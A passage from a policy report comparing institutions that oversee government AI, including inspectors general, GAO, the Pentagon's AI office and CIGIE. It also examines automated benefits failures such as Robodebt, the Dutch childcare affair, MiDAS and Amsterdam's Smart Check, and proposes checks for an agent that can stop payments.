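| The agency's IG | Knows the agency and has a legal right to its records | Covers one agency, and the appointer can usually dismiss the IG |
| Special IG for one program | Can follow the program across agencies | Closes when its mandate ends, and agencies may neglect its advice |
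| Central executive reviewer | Can compare agencies and hold up a launch | Works for a president who may want the launch |
| Auditor answering to the legislature | Doesn't depend on the executive for the job | Often arrives late and needs agencies to hand over records |

### An AI office inside the agency

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promotes AI and also oversees its responsible use. CDAO's *Organization* describes the office's mission as "accelerating" the adoption of AI, and lists "beating bureaucracy" as one of the mission's two parts. The office's Responsible AI Division has a similar double role. Officials told GAO, for an October 2026 report, that the division was meant to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". Promotion and oversight often fit together, since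 soldiers may avoid a system they don't trust, but the two conflict when a test shows that a system commanders want should wait.

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the same GAO report, adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The council that coordinates this work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. By April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

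GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output. Ten uses out of 378 can't represent the whole department, but some respondents lacked basic information about their own systems.

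Management can also demote or shrink an internal checker. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO down a level, to report to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared the move would sideline the office. Its acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, said the change was a chance "to move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Both could be right, because an office can deliver AI faster while losing influence over whether the AI is safe.

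The Pentagon's weapons-testing office fared worse. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Its staffing later partly recovered.

An agency still needs an office like this. Before launch, an in-house tester could have sent Dana's agent some blurry photos and rewritten the instruction about unreadable attachments, and nobody would have lost a payment. An IG can't rewrite the instruction. But an agency shouldn't count the office as independent oversight, because the managers who want the system can leave the tester's post empty.

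### The agency's IG and the special IG

Because an IG works inside an agency, its staff can build the expertise for in-depth reviews, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The Small Business Administration's IG, for example, spotted a fraud-detection pilot that was missing from the agency's AI inventory. But an IG generally oversees only one agency. If Dana's payroll figure passed through the Treasury before it reached the benefits agency, the benefits agency's IG could audit what the agent did with the figure but not how the Treasury produced it.

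Congress has sometimes dealt with this by creating a special IG, who follows one program across the government for a limited time. None is operating now. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) operated outside every department from 2008 until January 2026, and no agency head could cancel its audits. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) cites US efforts to build Afghanistan's courts, which involved four agencies. No single agency's IG could have examined all four.

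SIGAR made nearly 1,500 recommendations, helped convict 171 people and counted about $4.6 billion in actual and potential savings. It also identified at least $26 billion in waste, more than five times the savings. Its warnings "went largely unheeded", according to Defense One's *The $148 billion failure* (2025).

Part of the reason may be that SIGAR was outside every agency, which protected its reports from interference but didn't make anyone act on them. In 2020 SIGAR found that the Defense Department had a senior official to follow up on recommendations from the department's own IG and from GAO, but none for SIGAR's. Of the SIGAR recommendations the department had closed, it had carried out only 57% within a year. SIGAR also depended on others to prosecute its cases. In 2013 the deputy US ambassador in Kabul told a Justice Department official working with SIGAR to drop an investigation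 of two prominent Afghans.

The special IG for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (SIGTARP), which oversaw the bank rescue that began in 2008, had more success in court. SIGTARP's *Letter from the Special Inspector General* reports more than $11.4 billion recovered and 476 defendants prosecuted, of whom 328 went to prison. Its job was easier in one respect, because most of its suspects were presumably within reach of US courts. Not all of its results involved misuse of the rescue money, either. SIGTARP's *Notable Investigations* includes a $900 million payment by General Motors, which had received rescue money, for concealing a deadly ignition defect.

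A special IG would suit a large AI system that several agencies share for a fixed purpose, such as a two-year campaign against overpayments. It would suit agencies' general use of AI much less well, because that use has no end date and an IG responsible for all 3,611 listed uses would lack the close knowledge of one program that made earlier special IGs useful. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss a special IG at will too.

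### A central reviewer in the executive branch

Caputo's proposal for administrative law, described earlier, includes a central reviewer to audit agencies' AI. It would be modeled on the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which examines major regulations for the White House before agencies issue them. The reviewer would concentrate on AI that affects many people, makes high-stakes decisions, or operates in areas like benefits and immigration. It could also spot problems common to several agencies. Caputo would combine it with external audits by GAO and IGs and with audit units inside agencies, though those units may share the blind spots of the teams they review.

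A central reviewer's main advantage is that it would act for the president, so it could hold up an agency's launch without the constitutional difficulty an IG would face. For the same reason, it would be a poor check on anything the president wants. Caputo thinks it is unclear where the reviewer should sit and suggests the White House budget office as one option. That office told agencies to accelerate their use of AI in M-25-21, and it withheld CIGIE's money in 2025. A reviewer there might be good at catching an agency that had tested its agent badly, but would have trouble objecting to a mass benefits review the White House had ordered.

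The workload would also be heavy. A team that spent three weeks on each of the 445 high-impact uses that agencies listed for 2025 would need almost 26 years to review them all once, not counting updates. Finishing in a year would take 26 such teams. A small office would probably end up reading the agencies' own paperwork, so it might do more good by setting standard tests for others to run. Caputo notes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has some of the skills needed to set such tests.

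### An auditor who answers to the legislature

GAO can compare agencies across the government and work alongside other watchdogs. It audited the bank rescue program's accounts for 15 years while SIGTARP pursued fraud. GAO also made more than 70 recommendations, most of which the Treasury carried out.

Because GAO sits outside the agencies it audits, it is slower and less well informed than an internal watchdog. Its review of responsible AI at the Pentagon took two years, and some agencies refused it records for its audit of DOGE. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommends that the department and GAO agree on how to handle requests for highly sensitive information.

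GAO can't make an agency act, either. In July 2026 the Pentagon had 1,567 open GAO recommendations, according to Legis1. GAO's previous annual letter had listed 79 recommendations as priorities, and the department had since carried out 17 of them. In one recommendation that was still open in May 2026, GAO asked the Pentagon to define and identify its AI workforce. The Pentagon can hardly say how many people it needs to oversee AI until it has done this.

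The Netherlands Court of Audit has examined individual systems more closely. It audits the Dutch government, reports to parliament, and has board members who serve until retirement age. In 2021 it published a framework of questions about who is responsible for an algorithm, how the model and its data work, whether it respects privacy, and who can access the system. It then applied the framework to nine algorithms at different public bodies, ranging from simple rules to more complex models. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reported that three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

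Nine algorithms aren't enough to estimate a failure rate for a whole government, but asking every agency the same questions let readers compare them. The framework mostly covers controls, so an algorithm could pass and still decide individual cases wrongly. Dana's agent might have done quite well under it, since someone was responsible for the agent and its log was complete.

In 2024 the court surveyed 70 government organizations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these, and only about 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. The count relied on what the organizations chose to report, so there may have been more systems. The survey works well with the court's detailed audits, because the survey shows where AI is in use and the audits show whether the survey answers are accurate. GAO could do the same by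 following each government-wide review with case tests on a few benefits systems.

### Sharing specialists and placing them inside

A technical unit shared by many IGs would spare small OIGs from hiring their own specialists. At the $218,000 per employee implied by Homeland Security's budget, 30 specialists would cost about $6.5 million a year. The unit would also learn things that no single IG could. Many agencies are likely to rent the same few models, so if the unit found that one model treated blurry photos as blank pages, it could warn every IG whose agency uses that model.

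The specialists should work on loan to the IG who needs them. The IG's legal right to records would then cover their work, and the IG would still decide what to audit and what to publish. Three or four large OIGs could each employ part of the unit and pay for it from their own appropriations. The unit would then be harder to shut down than if it relied on CIGIE, which the budget office has already closed once. Because the IGs would share the unit's standard tests, they would also share any mistakes in them. If the tests didn't include photos, for example, every IG would miss Dana's problem, so GAO should occasionally check the tests.

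The specialists could also sit with the team that runs the agent. Anthropic, an AI company, has tried something similar. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

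METR's right to publish is broadly like an IG's, since an agency head can't rewrite an IG's semiannual report either. METR's staff may have easier access than the Homeland Security IG has had, but only because the company agreed to it, whereas IGs and bank examiners have a statutory right of access. An agency's IG could get similarly close access by placing two auditors with the team that runs Dana's agent. They might hear about the instruction on unreadable attachments the day someone wrote it. They might also come to like the team and excuse its mistakes, so the IG should rotate them every year or two and have someone else write the findings.

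### What peer review can check

An IG who hides a finding can do more harm than an empty post, because the public assumes somebody has looked. Since 1988 the law has required another federal audit office to review each OIG's internal controls and compliance with audit standards. Audit work is reviewed about every three years. The reviewers choose some finished audits and check, for example, whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether a supervisor reviewed the work.

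This is a good way to find sloppy auditing. Reviewers who read the working papers could notice that the auditors had gathered strong evidence about ignored photos and left it out of the report. They are much less likely to notice an audit that the IG never opened. The reviewers also know that another OIG will review them in turn, which may make them lenient.

AI makes more demanding peer review possible. If Dana's IG reports that an agent gets 1% of its cases wrong, a second OIG could take the same 300 cases, decide them again without seeing the first office's answers, and compare the results. A large difference would show that at least one office doesn't know how to test the agent.

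### The Integrity Committee

Peer review covers the quality of an IG office's work, while CIGIE's Integrity Committee handles allegations of misconduct by IGs and their senior staff. Most of the committee's members are IGs, and the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics have one representative each.

Suppose one of the auditors complains that Dana's IG deleted the finding about photos to please the agency head. A program manager first decides whether the complaint is relevant. Representatives of the Justice Department and the Office of Special Counsel then check whether their own offices should handle it, and the committee discusses it at its next meeting. If the committee wants an investigation, its chair asks another OIG to conduct it. The committee reviews the result and sends its own report to whoever appointed the IG, which could be the president or the agency head the IG is accused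 of trying to please.

GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) examined how this worked from October 2020 to March 2025. The committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. Some of this drop is expected, because anyone can send a complaint and the committee covers only a small group of officials. But about 14 complaints arrived each working day, and one person decided which to discard. The committee's standards required a lawyer to review the complaints that this person judged frivolous, but the chair ended those reviews in January 2021 and did not put the decision in writing. Without the reviews, nobody can be sure that the discarded complaints had no merit.

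GAO estimated from a random sample of 79 cases that only 24% met every deadline for opening and review. It also examined five of the 15 completed investigations. The law sets a limit of 150 days, after which the committee must keep Congress informed. The quickest of the five took 427 days and the slowest took 1,246, almost three and a half years. GAO chose these five by judgment, so they don't show how long the other ten took. The committee failed to send 10 of 73 required updates to Congress, and the OIGs doing the work failed to send the committee 37 of 90 monthly updates.

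In four of the five, the committee's conclusions differed from those of the investigating OIG, and the final reports didn't always explain why. In one case, investigators found that an official had lacked candor. The committee blamed the four years between the events and the investigation, and cleared the official. In another, it rejected a finding of abuse of authority without giving a reason. The committee is entitled to disagree with its investigators, but when IGs clear a fellow IG without explanation, it looks like a favor even if it isn't one. Long delays are also unfair to an innocent IG, who has to run an office under suspicion for years.

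Much of this comes from the committee's design. It had three full-time staff and one lawyer on loan, and it struggled to find OIGs willing to investigate. It relied on peer review to check the quality of those investigations, but no OIG had ever told it that peer reviewers had selected one to examine. The IGs for Defense and Agriculture, by contrast, have their own trained teams for cases against senior officials. CIGIE accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include restoring the second review of discarded complaints and explaining disagreements with investigators.

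### The bill to abolish CIGIE

Some House Republicans want to go much further. The Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act would abolish CIGIE and give its responsibilities to the White House budget office. The House Oversight Committee approved the bill shortly before the August 2026 recess. As of September 24, the House had not scheduled a vote, according to American Oversight's *A Bill to Abolish Watchdog Group Is Making Its Way Through Congress* (2026).

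Supporters of the bill cite GAO's findings, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026). Three weeks earlier, leaders of the House Oversight Committee (2026) had complained in a letter to CIGIE of "systemic failures" and almost five years of opacity. The letter describes GAO's sample of five as though it were all the investigations the committee had completed, but its main complaints are accurate. The bill also has a precedent, since the councils that coordinated IGs before CIGIE operated under the budget office's auspices, according to an older Congressional Research Service report.

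Opponents reply that the budget office lacks the expertise to train auditors and criminal investigators, and that the White House would gain influence over the people who investigate it. John Roth, a former Homeland Security IG, argues in POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026) that IGs also need a body of peers to maintain their standards and speak for them to Congress. American Oversight gives an example from January 2025, when CIGIE's chair wrote to the White House that its dismissals of IGs were legally insufficient, which a budget office employee could hardly have done.

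The opponents have the better case. GAO found that the small committee missed deadlines and explained itself badly, and more staff and clearer rules would help with both. Moving the work to the budget office wouldn't speed it up, and would put the president's staff in charge of complaints against IGs who had embarrassed the president. But CIGIE's independence isn't guaranteed either, because its members elect its chair and a president who replaces enough IGs changes who votes. Cheryl Mason, the Veterans Affairs IG who stopped issuing early alerts, was the chair to whom the House committee addressed its letter.

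### Who should investigate an IG

Congress could keep CIGIE for training, standards and peer review, and give the investigations to staff who aren't borrowed from other IGs. The cheaper option is a permanent team within the Integrity Committee. Doubling the committee's 2025 budget of $1.3 million would pay for about six investigators. A team that answered to Congress, perhaps at GAO, would be more independent of both the president and the IGs' colleagues. Like the Integrity Committee, it couldn't discipline anyone, but it could publish its findings.

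Outside investigators can question people under oath and find out why a finding disappeared, which peer reviewers usually can't do. But without written evidence, a dispute about a deleted paragraph can easily become one person's word against another's. OIGs should therefore keep a log for their own reports, like the AI agent's action log, that records every draft, who asked for each change, and why. If the agency head's office had asked Dana's IG to remove the page about blurry photos, the request would be in the log.

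## Oversight of automated benefits decisions

Governments were wrongly demanding money from benefit claimants with the help of computers long before they had AI agents. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan did so on a large scale, even though each had a watchdog that could have examined the system. Two of these systems worked mainly by fixed rules, and the third combined a risk score with harsh rules that officials applied. Amsterdam also tested a risk score but dropped it after a pilot.

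| System | Type | In use | Scale | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rule | 2015–2019 | Refunds to about 381,000 people | Two court cases |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Risk score plus officials' decisions | Score used from 2013 to 2020 | Tens of thousands of families | Journalists and members of parliament |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules | Automated fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 | About 40,000 people | A lawsuit and public pressure |
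| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Risk score | 2023 pilot | About 1,600 applications | The city's own tests |

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia calculates income support each fortnight, based on what a person earned in those two weeks. The tax office usually has only a total for a longer period, often a year. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, explains that the Department of Human Services had long compared the two sets of figures and found about 300,000 likely overpayments a year. Staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the riskiest. If a recipient couldn't supply payslips, staff asked the employer for payroll records.

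In 2015 the department stopped asking employers and left it to recipients to disprove the debt. If they didn't respond, the department divided the tax office's income total evenly across the period the employer had reported, a method called income averaging. Staff did this by hand until an online system took over in 2016. The department expected to carry out 783,000 of these reviews in the 2016–17 financial year.

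Suppose a student called Lee works full-time for the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, earning A$26,000 and claiming no benefit. Lee then studies for the other 13 fortnights, earns nothing and correctly receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In this simplified scheme, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

| During Lee's studies | What happened | What averaging assumes |
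|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

A 10% penalty would take the demand to $6,435, although Lee owes nothing. Averaging would have worked if the employer had reported that the job ended halfway through the year, but employers could give the whole tax year as the period of employment. Students were especially exposed because the Australian academic year doesn't match the tax year, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

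The department already knew about this problem. Its guidelines allowed averaging only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures, and warned that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked for only part of the year. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a reprint of the official inquiry's overview, reports that by late January 2017 the department had nevertheless used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

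### Warnings inside the departments

Officials raised doubts before the scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how an assistant director in the department's compliance branch worried in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts. Late that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a briefing that the law would have to change.

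The proposal that went to Cabinet a month later didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that a senior manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging.

Frontline staff saw the results once the letters went out. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records that some felt at risk of making incorrect decisions, and that one heard several suicide attempts over the phone. Their union raised serious concerns with ministers and executives from early 2017 but got little meaningful response. The warnings went to people who wanted the budgeted savings of A$4.77 billion. A channel that copied staff reports to the Ombudsman might have been more useful.

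### What Australia's Ombudsman knew

The Commonwealth Ombudsman takes complaints about federal agencies and can open investigations on its own initiative. It opened one into Robodebt on January 10, 2017, after a surge of complaints, according to its *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

The Ombudsman could enter the departments' premises and issue formal notices, with penalties for anyone who ignored them. But the office only requested documents, apparently because it assumed public servants would answer in good faith. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* reports the Royal Commission's finding that both departments gave incomplete answers and withheld key documents.

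Emails in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report show that on February 23, Social Services sent the Ombudsman's office new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort. Staff had drafted a reply that also included the unfavorable advice from 2014, but a department lawyer later wrote that there had been a decision "at Deputy Secretary level" to leave it out.

Louise Macleod, a senior official in the Ombudsman's office, found out about the 2014 advice anyway, because Human Services had already given her office the 2015 briefing for ministers, which mentioned the need to change the law. On February 24 she quoted that passage to Social Services and asked for the advice behind it. The department sent the advice on March 1 and said that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to address its concerns. The Commission concluded that this claim was misleading and that the senior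 department official who approved it had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to.

The Ombudsman's staff seem to have recognized that much of it was misleading. In a draft appendix dated March 10, Macleod and her legal team described averaging correctly, set out its faults and concluded that the law did not authorize it. The office cut that analysis before publishing the report in April, for reasons that are still unexplained. Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, instead wrote that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time", a standard by which Lee's debt of $5,850 would also be accurate.

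The report also contained strong evidence that the debts were often wrong. A casual worker it calls Ms C received a demand for $4,386.09, and a debt collector pursued her while she was disputing the debt. When staff recalculated it by hand, it fell to $507.55. The department told investigators that it had never modeled how often averaging would overstate debts. The Ombudsman called for more research into that risk, but could have started that research by having staff recalculate a random sample of the debts from payslips.

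InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Macleod told the Royal Commission her office would have called publicly for the scheme to be scrapped if it had received the legal advice in the documents she was shown. Some of those documents were new to her, and the departments' deception probably made her office less confident. But her team had the main 2014 advice by March 1 and reached its own conclusion nine days later. The office chose not to raise the alarm even though it had most of what it needed to do so.

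### How the report prolonged the scheme

Ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, which gave them a stronger defence than if the Ombudsman had never examined the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", as The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports. The Commission also criticized Glenn for not seeking outside legal advice.

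The scheme continued for another two and a half years after the report, despite several chances to stop it:

- Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefits decisions, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. Human Services recalculated the debts in those cases and kept using averaging in others. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other claimants couldn't rely on them.
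- In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalized and, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, didn't promptly tell Human Services about it.
- The Ombudsman raised legality again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded the office not to mention it in its next report. In that report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations, most of which concerned letters, fees and customer service.

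Two recipients eventually took the government to court. The first case led it to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averaging by itself could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later repaid A$746 million and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, so taxpayers lost about A$565 million.

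### New powers for the Ombudsman

An Act that took effect on February 15, 2025 implemented two of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. Agency heads and their staff now have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's office can also search an agency's electronic records remotely, and it is an offense not to give its officers reasonable help. Before this, the Ombudsman had to rely on the agency to find the right documents.

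The government expected agencies to block access to records that weren't relevant to an investigation. Iain Anderson, the current Ombudsman, told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that his office, not the agency, must decide what is relevant. He is right, because Social Services staff had at first argued that the 2014 advice was outside the scope of the Ombudsman's request.

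The new powers would have helped Macleod find the remaining documents sooner, but they wouldn't have kept her team's legal analysis in the report. Another of the Royal Commission's recommendations addresses that problem more directly by asking the Ombudsman to log communications with the agency during these investigations. The log should include requests to change a draft, and the Ombudsman should publish those requests with the report. Human Services employees had a good deal of input into the 2017 report, and readers should have been able to see that input.

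The corruption findings took nine years, so they came too late to deter anyone at the time. The National Anti-Corruption Commission didn't refer either official for prosecution because key admissions weren't admissible in a criminal trial.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an income-based benefit toward the cost of childcare. From 2013 it scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, using a model that learned from past cases. An official reviewed high-scoring applications, but Amnesty International later found that the model didn't show why the score was high. For part of this time the model's inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality.

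The score determined who was checked, but the rules and the officials caused most of the harm. In one group of cases, a fraud team stopped payments to hundreds of families because they used the same childminding agency. The administration also read the law as all-or-nothing. A parent who received €10,000 but failed to pay a few hundred euros of their own share of the childcare bill could have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019, so appeals did little to protect parents.

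In August 2017, the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published a report on 232 families whose benefits had stopped in 2014. He concluded that their treatment was disproportionately harsh and recommended an apology and compensation. He could demand information from the administration but couldn't order it to pay. The families got no compensation until after a government-appointed committee called for it in November 2019. His report covered only these families, so it didn't show how many others were in the same position or how the risk model worked.

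As in Australia, an internal lawyer had already told the agency it was wrong. In March 2017 she advised the tax administration that it had acted improperly toward these families and should compensate them. Her memo did not become public until 2020.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority had much stronger powers. It could impose bans, as it had on the same tax administration in 2018. But it learned too late how the administration was using nationality. It reported in July 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021. By then the administration had stopped using the model.

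Two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept asking for documents until the scale became clear. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament for passing the harsh law and the courts for upholding it. The government resigned in January 2021.

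The Dutch Ombudsman did better than Australia's because he identified an injustice and said so publicly. But he also needed a way to find out whether the 232 families were typical, and someone with authority who was required to answer him by a deadline. An auditor with access to the administration's files could have checked this in 2017 by drawing a random sample of stopped benefits from across the country.

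### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two didn't match. If the claimant didn't reply within about ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds.

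MiDAS also averaged income. It could spread an employer's quarterly pay figure across the weeks of the quarter, so someone who lost a job mid-quarter might appear to have claimed benefits while working. Robodebt made nearly the same mistake, but Michigan went further by treating the mismatch as evidence of dishonesty.

The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and a union had sued in federal court. It then reviewed old cases. The most widely quoted result, an error rate of 93%, comes from a first batch of 22,427. The full review, which the agency announced in August 2017, gives a better picture:

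| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these total roughly 44,000 wrongful findings. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. But 44% is still a terrible result. An agency that promises "a human in the loop" should have to show how often that human is right.

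Michigan's auditor general answers to the legislature and can examine state agencies' records. Despite this independence and access, the office published its audits of MiDAS and of the agency's service to claimants only in 2016, after the automated findings had stopped and too late to prevent the harm. A check of 50 fraud findings in early 2014 would almost certainly have revealed an error rate this high, and the auditor general was legally free to do one. The main lesson is that auditors should test a system in its first weeks of use if it can punish people.

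### Why Amsterdam stopped its pilot

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system after the childcare affair. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications to flag those needing closer review. The city excluded nationality, gender and age from the model's inputs, and chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* followed the project and published their account in June 2025.

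Before the launch, the city tested the model for bias and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers adjusted the training data and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city ran the model on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The alderman responsible ended the pilot that November.

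Amsterdam stopped its project without an order from any watchdog. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project, but the council could only advise. The city stopped mainly because it had planned to measure errors by group on real cases, had compared the model with its own staff, and did not yet depend on the model. By contrast, Robodebt went from a limited release of about 1,000 cases to 20,000 letters a week in a few months, and the government had already counted the savings in its budget.

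Amsterdam spent several hundred thousand euros on the project and then went back to relying on caseworkers, who may have biases that nobody measures as carefully. A pilot of this size could also miss errors affecting small groups. The project is still the best example here of scrutiny that worked, because the model's mistakes could have harmed hundreds of people at most.

### AI in US benefits agencies

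US agencies mostly use AI to sort, summarize and gather evidence for benefits decisions, and people still make many of the final decisions. Some current systems could repeat parts of the earlier failures.

The Social Security Administration's inspector general should start with Straight Through Processing, the system that handles Medicare applications from start to finish, and have trained staff redecide a sample of any applications it refuses.

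The Department of Veterans Affairs uses automated tools to help collect evidence for disability claims. Its inspector general has reviewed clinical chat tools, but that review reveals little about whether the claims tools miss medical records.

In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year trial in six states under which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or face a review before Medicare pays. Only a clinician can decide to refuse, but the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse treatments that patients need.

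The IG for Health and Human Services has already shown how to test this. For a 2022 report, the office had doctors and coding experts review the files for a random sample of 250 requests that large private Medicare insurers had refused. It found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The insurers' decisions weren't necessarily automated, but the same test would work on the new trial. The IG should publish a separate result for each company.

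States run unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, so a state auditor may learn of a failure before any federal inspector general does. In 2024 Nevada agreed to pay Google for a system that drafts decisions in unemployment appeals for a human referee to review. An error at this stage would be especially harmful because claimants use appeals to correct earlier errors.

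Medicaid may soon be a bigger concern. A 2025 federal law requires states to start checking by January 2027 whether many adults work or do another approved activity for at least 80 hours a month, or earn about $580 a month. States will have to match data on millions of people whose hours vary, which is close to the problem that Robodebt handled badly. Averaging income is much safer when the law authorizes it and the claimant benefits, as when the Medicaid law lets seasonal workers average their income over six months, which can keep them insured through a month without work.

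### Checks for an agent that can stop payments

Dana's agent shares some features with each of the failed systems. It matches payroll data as Robodebt did, relies on officials who may not know why it flagged a case, and can treat missing evidence as proof. It also reads letters and photos, so its mistakes are harder to find than an error in a formula. An agency should have four checks before such an agent can stop anyone's benefits.

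**Notices should reach the person.** A letter should give the amount, the dates, the evidence, the method of calculation and a phone number that someone answers, and should identify any document the agent couldn't read. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people made contact after the first letter, and the department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off later letters to push people online. An agency should therefore never treat silence as evidence of a debt. If Dana doesn't reply, a member of staff should try another address or call her.

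A person should review each stop the agent proposes before the recipient loses benefits. The reviewer should read the original documents before seeing the agent's conclusion, and should have to ask the employer for records if the dates are unclear. US law already requires something similar for some benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before their payments end, although it later allowed disability benefits to stop before a full hearing. If the agent proposes 200 stops a month and each review takes 30 minutes, the agency needs 100 staff hours a month, less than one full-time job.

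**Sampling of finished cases.** The IG should draw a random sample of stops each month and have trained staff decide them again. The sample must include people who never replied, because they made up most of the victims of averaging and are the least likely to appeal. A smaller sample should cover approvals and closed cases, where the agent may have underpaid someone. The IG should also receive every appeal decision that goes against the agent. Three appeals lost on the same ground should prompt a review of all similar cases. The Australian tribunal's rulings never led to such a review.

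If the sample contains too many errors, the agent should lose its power to stop payments but continue to approve them. With 60 stops in the sample, a rule that suspends the agent for more than six errors would almost never suspend one that is wrong 3% of the time, but in about 97% of samples it would suspend one that is wrong 20% of the time. The same rule would have suspended MiDAS in the first month.

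These checks take staff time and also cost money. Suppose the review delays each stop by half a month, and Dana's benefit of $1,200 a month is typical. The government would then pay an extra $600 for each justified stop. Without the review, a claimant whose benefit was wrongly stopped would lose $1,200 for each month it took to correct the mistake.

| Share of stops that are wrong | Extra payments from the delay | Claimants' losses if errors last one month | Claimants' losses if errors last three months |
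|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (100 of 200) | $60,000 | $120,000 | $360,000 |
| 5% (10 of 200) | $114,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 |

If the agent is wrong half the time, the review is clearly worthwhile. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, the delay costs the government more than the errors cost claimants, even if each error takes three months to fix. This is a serious argument for letting a very accurate agent act faster. But the table gives equal weight to a dollar lost by the Treasury and a dollar lost by a tenant. The government can often recover an overpayment from later benefits, while someone who is evicted can't get the home back by winning an appeal. The agency also can't know the error rate is 5% until somebody has checked. It could start by reviewing every stop, then shorten the review for types of case in which the IG's samples show that the agent has stayed accurate over several versions.

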